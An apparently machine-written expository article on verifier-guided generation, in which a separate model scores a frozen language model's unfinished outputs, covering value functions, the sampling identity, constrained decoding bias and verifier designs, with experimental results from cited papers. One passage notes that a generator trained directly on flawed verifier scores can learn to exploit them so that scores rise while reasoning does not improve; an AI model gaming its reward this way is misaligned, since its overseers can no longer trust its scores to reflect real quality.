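# Verifier-guided generation: training a separate model to score the unfinished outputs of a frozen language model

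## A fixed text generator and a second model that scores its unfinished output

Verifier-guided generation is a technique for improving a language model's output without changing the model. A second model, the verifier, scores the text while it is still incomplete, and a simple program uses the scores to decide which continuations to keep, drop or regenerate. Most work on it concerns tasks where an answer is right or wrong, such as mathematics and programming, though some of the earliest work concerned style.

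A small programming task from *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all the parts. CodeLlama, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, had to write tests for a short Python function that appends an item to a list and returns the result. The function was given an arbitrary name, such as `ovs`, and the model had to write eight test cases, one per line. A correct line would be `assert ovs([2], 1) == [2, 1]`, but CodeLlama wrote `assert ovs([2], 1) == [1, 2]`. Four of the eight lines in that answer are wrong, but all eight would be right for a function that inserts the item in sorted order. The errors therefore follow a pattern that a second model might learn to detect.

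### One token at a time

A language model does not produce such a line in one go. It works with tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution. A sampling program draws one token from it, appends the token, and runs the model again on the longer text. The unfinished output at any point, from its first token up to the latest, is a prefix. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prefix before it (and from the prompt, which stays the same throughout):

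$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

When the line reads `assert ovs([2], 1) == [`, the model might give probability 0.6 to `1`, 0.35 to `2`, and the remaining 0.05 to all other tokens (these numbers are invented for illustration). The program will then draw `1` more often than not, and after that the most likely ending by far is `[1, 2]`. Ordinary sampling never erases a token, so a single wrong draw makes the whole line wrong.

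The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Freezing a model means leaving its weights unchanged, as Botta and colleagues did with CodeLlama throughout their experiment. A frozen generator always computes the same distribution for a given prefix. A guiding program can still change which samples are kept, and therefore which prefixes the generator continues.

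### Scoring finished and unfinished text

The older and simpler way to use a verifier is to score only finished outputs. A verifier used this way is called an outcome verifier. In best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N complete outputs and the program returns the one with the highest score. Test cases hardly need a learned model for this, since running the finished line against the function shows whether it passes.

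This does not work with half a line. `assert ovs([2], 1) == [1` is not legal Python, so there is nothing to run. A process verifier is a model that scores a prefix like this one, but the score is only an estimate. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), a paper on translating programs between languages, points out that a high learned score cannot certify that a partial program has a continuation that will compile and pass its tests. The paper's method runs real compilers and tests during generation, but it has to do so at structural boundaries in the code, while a learned score is available after every token.

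A perfect score is harder to define than it seems. Botta and colleagues define an idealised process verifier that outputs 1 if some continuation of the prefix gives a valid output, and 0 if none does. This verifier would give the prefix ending in `[1` a score of 1, because `[1, 2][::-1]` reverses the list and makes a correct test. But CodeLlama is unlikely to write that. A more useful score would reflect how well the frozen generator usually does from a given prefix, and it would be low here. This is roughly what the literature means by the prefix's value.

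A program can use a process verifier to guide generation in a loop, without changing the generator. Suppose the generator proposes `1` and the verifier scores the prefix ending in `[1` at 0.05. The program rejects the token and samples again. If the generator then proposes `2` and the new prefix scores 0.9, the program keeps the token and moves on to the next position.

The scored unit can be larger than a token. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs the loop over steps in a chain of reasoning. The program accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on the step's scores, and allows up to five proposals per step. If it rejects all five, it picks one anyway, favouring those with better scores. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) applies the loop to blocks of tokens. If a block scores below a threshold, the program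 generates four alternative versions and replaces the original with the one that scores best.

Checking unfinished outputs can take far fewer generator calls than checking only complete ones, as a toy example from Botta and colleagues shows. A generator produces strings of D zeros and ones by flipping a fair coin for each digit, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. If the program checks only complete strings, each attempt takes D calls to the generator and succeeds with probability 1/2^D, so the expected number of calls is 2^D · D. If a perfect process verifier checks each digit as it appears, the program can redraw a wrong digit immediately, so each position takes two calls on average and the whole string takes 2D. For a string of twenty digits, that is about 21 million calls against 40. These counts exclude calls to the verifier and assume that it never errs.

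Real gains are far smaller. In the test-writing experiment, the program erased and rewrote a few tokens whenever a trained verifier gave a low score. Of the requested tests, 71.4% came out both correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for the best ordinary sampling that Botta and colleagues could find. The standard error on the 66.0% figure is 4.2 points, so the size of the improvement is quite uncertain. A fake verifier that returned random scores reached 66.3%, which suggests that any gain comes from the trained verifier's scores and not from the rewriting itself.

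### Where the idea came from

Steering a fixed generator with a classifier of prefixes goes back at least to *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), which controlled attributes such as formality, topic and poetic form. The classifier estimates from a prefix the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute. *FUDGE* multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's estimate for the prefix extended with that token, rescales the products to sum to one, and samples.

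Looking ahead in this way matters. In one test the system had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line rhyming with "fear". After seven syllables the word "clear" would already have made sense, but the line would have ended too early. The system produced "pretty" first, and "clear" then landed on the tenth syllable. Over 154 couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, 44% of the guided completions passed a rule-based check of metre, rhyme and sentence ending. The unguided generator never passed. (Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, so the check is a narrow one.)

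Verifiers for correctness came from work on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model to pick the best of 100 finished solutions from a generator that they had tuned only briefly. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested whether it helps to label the individual steps. Human annotators marked the first step in each solution with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that someone would have to undo before reaching the right answer. Every step before it counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. For choosing among finished solutions, a verifier trained on these step labels gave a final-answer error rate of 14.1%, only slightly better than the 14.8% from one trained on final answers alone. In early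 experiments, Uesato and colleagues also used the scores to choose each step as the solution grew, as verifier-guided generation does. This gave a final-answer error rate one or two points higher than scoring complete solutions.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels (800,000, on 75,000 solutions). The verifier trained on steps was now clearly better, and with it the system solved 78.2% of a held-out set of problems. They used one fixed generator at each scale of experiment and did not improve it by reinforcement learning, because they wanted to study the verifier alone. They applied the verifier to finished solutions, multiplying the step scores to get one score for the whole. Among these early papers, only the one by Uesato and colleagues used a verifier of correctness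 to steer the writing itself. In one experiment, their program sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the one that the step-trained verifier scored highest and continued from there. But they used the resulting solutions to train the generator further, so it was not frozen. Yang and Klein steered the text during writing, but for style, while Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues ranked finished solutions. Verifier-guided generation with a frozen generator combines steering during writing with a verifier of correctness.

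Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues call reward models "outcome-supervised" or "process-supervised" according to their training labels. But a model trained only on final answers can still score prefixes, and the one that Uesato and colleagues built did so after every step. Sorting verifiers by what they score is clearer. An outcome verifier scores finished outputs and a process verifier scores prefixes, regardless of their training labels.

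### Why leave the generator alone

The simplest reason to freeze the generator is that companies offer many strong models only as a service and keep the weights private. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) lists GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 as models that outsiders cannot fine-tune in the usual way for this reason. Yang and Klein considered it an advantage that their method needs only the generator's output probabilities.

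This advantage is weaker than it used to be. FUDGE-style steering requires token-level access, as *ExecTune* (2026) notes, and the large services restrict that access. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message in which the service refuses to return token probabilities for reasoning models. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a request that supplies the start of the answer for the model to continue returns an error, as it already did on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 has the same interface as 5.1. An outsider can still collect complete answers from such a service and rank them, but needs an open-weight model, or their own, to reject the last token of a half-written test case and have the model continue from the corrected line.

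A second advantage is that developers can repair or replace the verifier without changing the generator. They can also use several verifiers at once. For the couplets, Yang and Klein trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence ending and added up their log-probabilities. Replacing the generator is not always as easy. Yang and Klein's classifiers work with any generator that divides text into the same tokens, but the verifier that Botta and colleagues trained for the Python tests takes CodeLlama's internal representations as input, so a new generator would need a new verifier.

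Process verifiers learn from imperfect labels and have systematic flaws. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a generator trained directly on their scores can learn to exploit those flaws, so that the scores rise but the reasoning does not improve. Freezing the generator prevents this because the verifier's scores never change the generator's weights. The flaws can still cause errors, however, because a program that searches through many candidates for the highest score will sometimes find one that scores well by mistake. Fadeeva and colleagues list such over-optimisation among the known weaknesses of learned verifiers.

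Verifier-guided generation takes more computation per answer, because the model generates tokens that are then rejected and the verifier has to run too. The amount of extra computation depends heavily on the scheme. Ranking 100 complete solutions requires generating all 100. In the best setting for the Python tests, the program could go back at most four times and erase four tokens each time, so it rewrote no more than 16 tokens in an answer of up to 384. The loop used by Fadeeva and colleagues falls somewhere between these two. Even with their mildest guidance, about 46% of steps used all five proposals without accepting one. Botta and colleagues count tokens because many providers charge by the token, but they caution that token counts are not the same as waiting time. Hardware can often generate several complete outputs in parallel in less time than it would take to generate them one after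 another.

Whether the extra computation improves the text depends on the verifier. This raises three questions: how to train a model to score unfinished text, which outputs and how many it must see in training before its scores are reliable, and how its mistakes affect the finished text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors that look harmless at a single step can add up over a long output until the guidance fails completely.

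## What the score of an unfinished output should mean

A process verifier scores text that nobody can check yet, and researchers disagree about what the score should measure. It could measure whether the prefix can still become a correct output, whether the latest step is correct, or how often the generator would complete the prefix correctly. These measures can differ sharply for the same prefix, and the choice affects which texts a guided generator produces.

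### Completability, step correctness and value

Completability is the most lenient measure. It is 1 if any valid continuation exists and 0 if none does, and the idealised verifier of Botta and colleagues outputs this value. It does not depend on the generator, which is why the half-written test ending in `[1` scored 1.

A step is correct if it is true and follows from what comes before it, regardless of what comes after. The annotators who labelled solutions for Uesato and colleagues and for Lightman and colleagues judged steps in roughly this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes process reward models in terms of step correctness, with each step labelled −1, 0 or 1, and lists value functions as a separate kind of model.

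The value of a prefix concerns what comes next, and it depends on the generator. Write $x_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ tokens of an output with $n$ tokens, $x_{<i}$ for the prefix just before token $i$, and $r$ for the final reward. The value is the average final reward when the frozen generator writes the remaining tokens by ordinary sampling:

$$V(x_{\le i})=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\big|\;x_{\le i}\,\big].$$

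If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a prefix is the probability that the generator will complete it correctly. A prefix has a value of 0.3 if 30 of every 100 completions are correct.

Suppose a solution starts adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time. Its first few steps are correct and it could be completed correctly, but a generator prone to mistakes will probably make one before the end, so the value is low. A solution that contains a false statement may also have a high value, if the generator later corrects the statement or never uses it.

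*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) compares verifiers trained on the two kinds of label. One was trained on 860,000 samples with value-type labels, which are based on how often a model reached the right answer from each step. The other was trained on 264,000 samples in which humans had judged the steps. When the verifiers picked the best of eight finished solutions, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 65.9% for the value-type verifier and 64.9% for the human-labelled one. This difference means little, since a simple majority vote among the eight solutions reached 66.2%. On ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step or report that there is none, the value-type verifier scored 40.1 and the human-labelled one 56.5. The training sets differed in more than their labels, but this gap is large enough to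 suggest that a model trained to predict success can be poor at locating mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues regard this as a defect, because they want a verifier that checks reasoning. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that scores for steps should serve the final answer, and that a generator may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it discovers that answer. They propose to score progress, the change in value that a step brings about:

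$$A(x_{\le i})=V(x_{\le i})-V(x_{<i}).$$

Here $i$ counts steps of reasoning, each of which may be many tokens long. Setlur and colleagues give the example of a search that can keep only two prefixes. One step lowers the value of its prefix by 0.05, say from 0.60 to 0.55. Another raises the value of a different prefix by 0.20, say from 0.25 to 0.45. A search that keeps the prefixes with the highest values can retain the harmful step and discard the helpful one. They therefore rank prefixes by a combination of value and progress. With these scores, their search was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome verifier.

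Progress and value can rank candidates differently only when a search compares continuations of different prefixes. They rank continuations of the same prefix identically, because progress subtracts the value before the step, and that value is the same for all of them.

### The target distribution and the sampling identity

To choose among these scores, one has to know what the guidance is meant to produce. Rohatgi and colleagues formulate the aim as a distribution over finished outputs. It is the generator's own distribution $P$, reweighted by the final reward:

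$$P^*(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;r(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It equals the average reward of the unguided generator, which is also the value of the empty prefix. If the reward is always 0 or 1, wrong outputs get probability zero and correct ones keep their relative probabilities. If the generator is three times as likely to write one correct proof as another, the same holds under the target distribution.

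Keeping these proportions matters when the reward measures only part of what makes a text good. Yang and Klein give the example of a Spanish-to-English translator that should write formally. A formal translation is useless if it changes the meaning of the Spanish, and only the generator's probabilities carry information about whether it does. Botta and colleagues point out that many tasks don't require keeping the proportions. Someone who needs a proof or a working program usually needs just one, and then any method that reliably finds a valid output will do.

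Sampling from the target distribution seems to require a list of all possible outputs with their rewards. Exact values make the list unnecessary. To see why, add up the target probabilities of all outputs that begin with a given prefix. Every term contains the factor $P(x_{\le i})$. The rest of the sum is the average reward over completions, which is the value:

$$P^*(x_{\le i})=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x_{i+1},\dots,x_n}P(x_{\le i})\,P(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n\mid x_{\le i})\,r(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{P(x_{\le i})\,V(x_{\le i})}{Z}.$$

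Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives the target's probability for the next token:

$$P^*(x_i\mid x_{<i})=P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\;\frac{V(x_{\le i})}{V(x_{<i})}.$$

Because the denominator is the same for every candidate token, a program can multiply, rescale and sample as FUDGE does, using exact values instead of the classifier's estimates. If it does this at every position, its finished outputs follow the target distribution exactly, without backtracking. This follows from multiplying the formula over a whole output. Each value cancels with the next denominator, so the value terms reduce to the final reward divided by $Z$.

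For a reward of 0 or 1 the identity is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The value is then the probability of a correct ending given the prefix, and the formula reads

$$P(x_i\mid x_{<i},\text{correct})=P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\;\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid x_{\le i})}{P(\text{correct}\mid x_{<i})}.$$

Yang and Klein derived FUDGE from this form, with "formal" or "rhymes" in place of "correct". *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this form for outputs that must obey a formal grammar, and identifies it as a case of Doob's h-transform, a construction from probability theory that conditions a random process on a future event. The factor $V(x_{\le i})/V(x_{<i})$ again measures progress, but as a ratio instead of a difference.

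### A penalty for leaving the generator's distribution

Rewards are often graded, and developers may want to limit how far guidance moves the text away from what the generator would have written. A common objective for a new distribution $\pi$ subtracts a penalty from its average reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/P)$ over outputs drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The best possible $\pi$ is another reweighting of the generator:

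$$P^*_\beta(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\exp\!\big(r(x_1,\dots,x_n)/\beta\big)}{Z_\beta}.$$

Substituting this formula into the objective gives $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P^*_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $P^*_\beta$, so $P^*_\beta$ is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as an update of beliefs, with the generator as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence.

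The sampling identity still holds when $\exp(r/\beta)$ replaces $r$. The value of a prefix is then the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the generator's completions. This differs from applying the exponential to the average reward, because occasional high rewards count for more.

Suppose the generator is right 10% of the time and the reward is 0 or 1. With $\beta=1$, the target distribution multiplies the odds of a correct output by about 2.7, so it is right 23% of the time. With $\beta=0.2$, it multiplies the odds by about 148 and is right 94% of the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of a wrong output goes to zero and the target distribution approaches the Bayes' rule version.

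### Two coin flips that must include a zero

A two-bit example shows why completability is not enough to reach the target distribution. A generator flips a fair coin for each bit, and an output is valid if it contains at least one 0. The valid outputs are 00, 01 and 10. The generator gives each probability 1/4, so each has probability 1/3 under the target distribution.

Suppose first that the program filters by completability. Both first bits pass, because 0 already meets the requirement and 1 can still be followed by 0, so each has probability 1/2. After a 0, both second bits pass, so 00 and 01 each have probability 1/4. After a 1, the filter blocks another 1, so 10 has probability 1/2.

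Weighting by value corrects this at the first bit. A first 0 has value 1, because every ending is valid. A first 1 has value 1/2, because the generator follows it with a 0 only half the time. Multiplying by the generator's probabilities gives 1/2 · 1 = 1/2 for the 0 and 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 for the 1, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. At the second bit, the 2/3 splits evenly between 00 and 01 and the 1/3 all goes to 10, so each of the three has probability 1/3.

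| Output | Generator alone | Filtering by completability | Weighting by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Botta and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs for strings of any length D. The filter makes one string, all 1s except for a final 0, twice as likely as each of the others. This distortion is negligible for long strings, but other constraints produce much larger distortions.

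Software that forces a language model to write valid JSON, a common data format, usually does this kind of filtering, blocking the tokens that would break the grammar at each position and rescaling the rest. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) traces the resulting bias to a check that covers only the text so far and ignores how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. Nie, Meng and colleagues measured how far the filtered outputs are from the target distribution in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026). They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and is 1/6 in the two-bit example.

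For Qwen3-8B, an open language model, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. It reached 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets. Without the filter, the model wrote a valid bracket string only about once in ten million attempts, so the values of the allowed tokens were tiny and very uneven. In a separate test with a toy generator, the filtered bracket strings averaged 5.85 symbols when they should have averaged 2.77, and they were nested too deeply. All of them were valid, so checking only validity would have missed the problem.

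Nie and colleagues prove that filtering is exact only when all allowed tokens have the same value, as does *Attention Meets Reachability*. Their values are often nearly equal in simple formats with many valid endings. This is much less plausible for mathematics or code, where one approach can be far easier for the generator to finish than another.

Some methods also adjust the strength of the guidance. Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the generator's probability for a finished output by the verifier's score raised to a power α. With α = 0 the generator is unguided, α = 1 gives the usual reweighting, and larger values favor high-scoring outputs more strongly. This is a coherent target for whole outputs, but raising each prefix's value to the same power does not produce it. In the two-bit example, squaring the values gives the first bits weights of 1 and 1/4, so the outputs 00, 01 and 10 have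 probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Squaring the final rewards would leave the target unchanged, because they are all 0 or 1. Yang and Klein noted that they could strengthen the guidance in FUDGE by scaling the classifier's output, but decided against it because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

### What an error-free verifier saves

Accurate scores for prefixes also save computation, sometimes an exponential amount. Botta and colleagues prove that some tasks are intractable without them. In one construction, an output is a string of D bits, valid if it has an even number of ones. The generator flips a fair coin for each of the first D − 1 bits. It then picks the last bit to make the number of ones odd, unless the first D − 1 bits match a secret string, in which case it makes the number even. An acceptable output must be valid and have a non-zero probability under the generator,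 so there is exactly one. Querying the generator on any string of D − 1 bits other than the secret reveals only that it is not the secret.

According to the theorem, any algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) generator calls in expectation. The constant is slightly too high, because trying the strings in random order finds the secret after about half of them on average. The growth is still exponential, and for D = 20, half of 2^19 is about 262,000 calls.

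Exact values make the search unnecessary because a prefix has a positive value if it agrees with the secret and 0 otherwise. The program can redraw each wrong bit as soon as it appears, and it finishes in 39 calls on average for D = 20. Completability, as Botta and colleagues define it, would not help here. Any string shorter than D bits can be extended to one with an even number of ones, so every such prefix scores 1, even though this generator almost never writes the needed bit.

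A second theorem shows that generation can be hard even when the generator is completely transparent. It uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose numbers from a list of whole numbers so that they add up to a target. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the target 14, the answer is 5 and 9, which can be written as the bit string 0101. Checking a proposed string only requires adding up the chosen numbers. Finding a valid one is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm is fast on all instances, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the generator gives every string a positive probability, for example by choosing each bit with a coin flip, then a fast method for generating valid strings would also solve knapsack problems quickly.

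A completability verifier would make this task easy for the generator. In the small example, it would reject a first bit of 1 immediately, because no selection from 5, 8 and 9 adds up to the remaining 11. But the verifier would have to solve a knapsack problem to do this, and in the other construction it would need the secret string. The theorems count calls to the generator but not the computation behind the verifier's answers, so they show how much a good verifier helps but not that anyone can build one with modest resources.

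Rohatgi and colleagues explain the savings with the coverage ratio. For whole outputs, it is the largest factor by which the target's probability exceeds the generator's. For single steps, it is the largest such factor for one token given its prefix:

$$C_{\text{output}}=\max_{x}\frac{P^*(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)},\qquad C_{\text{step}}=\max_{i,\,x_{\le i}}\frac{P^*(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{P(x_i\mid x_{<i})}.$$

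In the earlier toy task, the string of twenty zeros has probability 1 under the target distribution and 1/2^20 under the generator, so the ratio per output is about a million. For a single digit, the probabilities are 1 and 1/2, so the ratio per step is 2. Checking every digit therefore reduced the number of calls from about 21 million to 40. In general, sampling complete outputs until one is accepted takes a number of attempts proportional to the ratio per output. Stepwise guided sampling with exact values takes a number of calls roughly proportional to the ratio per step times the number of steps.

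A cleverer search over finished outputs cannot close this gap in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a lower bound for algorithms that can check only finished outputs. In their proof, a randomly chosen fraction 10/C of all strings earns a reward, where C is the allowed ratio per output. An algorithm that makes at most C/40 checks will probably not find a rewarded string. It then cannot distinguish this task from one in which no output earns a reward, so it cannot sample correctly for both.

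The sampling identity shows where the saving comes from. With a reward of 0 or 1, the ratio for a correct output is one divided by the generator's success rate. The ratio for a single step is the value after the step divided by the value before it, and the product of these step ratios along any correct output is the ratio for the whole output. A success rate of one in a million can come from about twenty steps that each double the value, in which case checking at every step helps enormously. If it comes instead from one token that the generator writes once in a million attempts, the ratio for that step is a million. A perfect verifier would recognise the right token, but a program that relies on the generator to propose it would still need about a million attempts on average.

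On easy tasks, sampling step by step may not save any generator calls. On the two-bit task, both ways of sampling need 8/3 calls on average. This task is also a counterexample to Rohatgi and colleagues' claim that the ratio per step never exceeds the ratio per output. After a first 1, the target distribution requires a 0, which the generator writes half the time, so the ratio at that step is 2, while the ratio per output is only 4/3.

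### Why exact values are rarely available

A value is an average over every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only ten tokens left to write, there are about 10^47 completions. For some tasks, a program can shorten the calculation by working backwards from finished outputs, because the value of a prefix is the average of the values of its one-token extensions, weighted by the generator's probabilities. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings and removed the distortion almost completely. The same method works for simple patterns and for brackets with a limit on length and depth.

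Grammars in general are unlikely to have such a shortcut. Nie and colleagues prove that computing the value exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as program syntax. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. The proof uses a generator that picks every symbol uniformly at random, so the value of a one-symbol prefix is the share of its possible endings that are grammatical. Computing these values for all first symbols would give the number of grammatical strings of a given length, and counting those strings is already known to be #P-hard. *GrammarRL* (2026) likewise calls the exact target distribution generally impractical to compute. For mathematics or code, the correctness of an answer usually has even less structure to exploit.

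Sampling completions of an unfinished output gives an estimate of its value. On the bracket task with the toy generator, eight rollouts for each candidate token reduced the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.018, but required about 86 extra runs of the model per position. That is too slow to do during generation, so developers train a verifier to predict the value instead, and accept errors that can build up over a long output.

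An exact value is also specific to one generator. Setlur and colleagues show that how useful a step appears depends heavily on which model finishes the prefix. A very strong model can succeed as often after a step that merely restates the question as after one that makes real progress, because it would have solved the problem anyway. A very weak model fails from almost any prefix, so its success rate doesn't separate good steps from bad ones either. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, chosen because its success rate does distinguish the generator's good steps from its bad ones. Such scores can improve a search, but the sampling identity requires the generator's own values.

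Training the generator also changes the values that a value function has to predict, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. They stay fixed when the generator is frozen.

If the generator is replaced with one that uses the same tokens, FUDGE's classifier still runs, but sampling is no longer exact. Suppose the new generator in the two-bit task still flips a fair coin for the first bit and after a 0, but follows a 1 with a 0 nine times out of ten. The value of a first 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the output 10 should now have probability 0.47. A program that still uses the old value produces 10 only a third of the time.

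## How the verifier is built on or beside the frozen generator

A verifier must use little enough compute to run repeatedly as the text grows. The designs that need the least compute reuse the generator's computations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. In CodeLlama 7B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

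The generator's hidden states can contain information about mistakes that its output probabilities lack. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* reports that, on small Sudoku puzzles, a linear classifier on the hidden states rated a wrong cell as more suspicious than a right one about 84% of the time. Ranking cells by the generator's confidence in each digit, with the least confident first, put the wrong cell ahead only about 69% of the time.

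A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a generator with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token. The table compares five verifier designs by this measure, assuming that any separate verifier also has 7 billion parameters.

| Design | Input | Output | Usually runs | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | One hidden state | One score | After each token | About 16 thousand per token |
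| Small network | Hidden states of a step | One score | After each step | 4 to 20 million per hidden state |
| Adapter on the generator | Text so far | One score | After each block | About 14 billion per token read |
| Separate language model | Text so far | A score at every token | After each token or step | About 14 billion per token read |
| Verifier that writes a judgement | Problem and steps | A critique, then a score | After each step or at the end | About 14 billion per token read or written |

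### A linear layer on the hidden states

Botta and colleagues built the smallest kind of verifier twice, first for a toy generator and then for CodeLlama. For the toy generator, they trained a small transformer to write balanced strings of round and square brackets, 32 symbols long. About a fifth of the opening brackets in its training strings were square. To provoke mistakes, they gave it beginnings of 25 to 31 symbols in which square brackets were much more common. They collected 441 beginnings that led to an error, used a rule-based parser to find the first wrong symbol in each completion, and ended each error string at that symbol. They added 441 correct strings with the same distribution of lengths, so that the verifier could not use length to tell correct strings from errors.

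The verifier takes the last-layer hidden state of the final symbol, which has 512 numbers, and multiplies it by a 512-by-2 matrix to get one score for "correct" and one for "error". Botta and colleagues trained it on 792 of the 882 strings and tested it on the other 90. Over ten repetitions, it classified 93% of the test strings correctly, with a standard error of 3.9 points. The matrix has 1,024 entries for 792 training strings, which they call slightly over-parameterised. But only the difference between the two scores decides the label, so the effective number of parameters is closer to 512.

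A verifier this small can work because the generator's mistakes resemble each other. When Botta and colleagues plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, the error strings fell into a few clusters. In a later check, 222 of 225 mistakes were wrong closing brackets.

The CodeLlama experiments used almost the same recipe but also compared layers, deeper networks and score thresholds for rejecting a prefix. The table gives the share of 800 requested tests that were both correct and distinct, averaged over five runs. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the verifier is a single linear layer on layer 27 and the threshold is 0.1.

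| Verifier | Distinct correct tests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker that knows the right answers | 0.719 | 0.022 |
| Linear layer on layer 27 | 0.714 | 0.011 |
| Network of four layers | 0.699 | 0.038 |
| Linear layer on layer 31, the last | 0.688 | 0.028 |
| Network of two layers | 0.687 | 0.035 |
| Network of eight layers | 0.684 | 0.015 |
| Linear layer on layer 27, threshold 0.5 | 0.676 | 0.019 |
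| Random scores | 0.663 | 0.027 |
| No verifier, best ordinary sampling | 0.660 | 0.042 |

Five runs per setting are too few to establish any of these differences firmly. Layer 27 beats the last layer by 0.026, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.030 if the runs are independent. Its lead is 0.051 over random scores, with a standard error of 0.029, and 0.054 over ordinary sampling, with a standard error of 0.043.

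More encouragingly, 13 of the 14 layers that Botta and colleagues tried beat ordinary sampling, although all 13 comparisons rely on the same uncertain baseline of 0.660. They write that even a poorly chosen layer does better than ordinary sampling, but layer 11 scored only 0.650. They suggest that the last layer is too specialised in predicting the next token. This is plausible, but the scores don't rise smoothly towards layer 27. Layer 3 scored 0.700 and layer 25 scored 0.672, so much of the variation between layers may be noise.

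The deeper networks classified held-out prefixes slightly more accurately than the linear layer (0.97 against 0.96), but the generated tests did not improve. The tests may not have become worse either, since the largest drop, 0.030, has a standard error of 0.019. A better verifier could hardly have helped, because even the rule-based checker, which never misjudges a test, raised the result by only 0.005. Botta and colleagues conclude that CodeLlama itself was the bottleneck. That conclusion applies to an easy verification task, checking tests for one short function, and harder tasks may leave more room for a better verifier.

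The lower threshold makes sense because the program could go back only four times per answer, so it had to correct only prefixes that were almost certainly wrong. In the best setting, the advantage of a threshold of 0.1 over one of 0.5 is again uncertain, at 0.038 with a standard error of 0.022. It is much clearer when CodeLlama samples more randomly, at a temperature of 1.2, where the lower threshold gave 0.440 (standard error 0.026) and the higher one gave 0.334 (standard error 0.013).

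The verifier's own arithmetic is negligible, but it can score a new token only after the generator has processed that token and produced its hidden state. This pass is wasted if the program rejects the token, but adds no computation if the program keeps it, because the generator has to run the same pass to predict the next token. Comparing 50 candidates for the same position would take 50 passes.

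### Small networks that read a step or a whole set of answers

A different kind of output avoids those passes. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, train a network that computes a vector $z_t$ from the current hidden states. The score of a candidate token $v$ is the product of this vector with $e_v$, the vector that the generator already uses for that token in its output layer:

$$r_t(v)=z_t^{\top}e_v.$$

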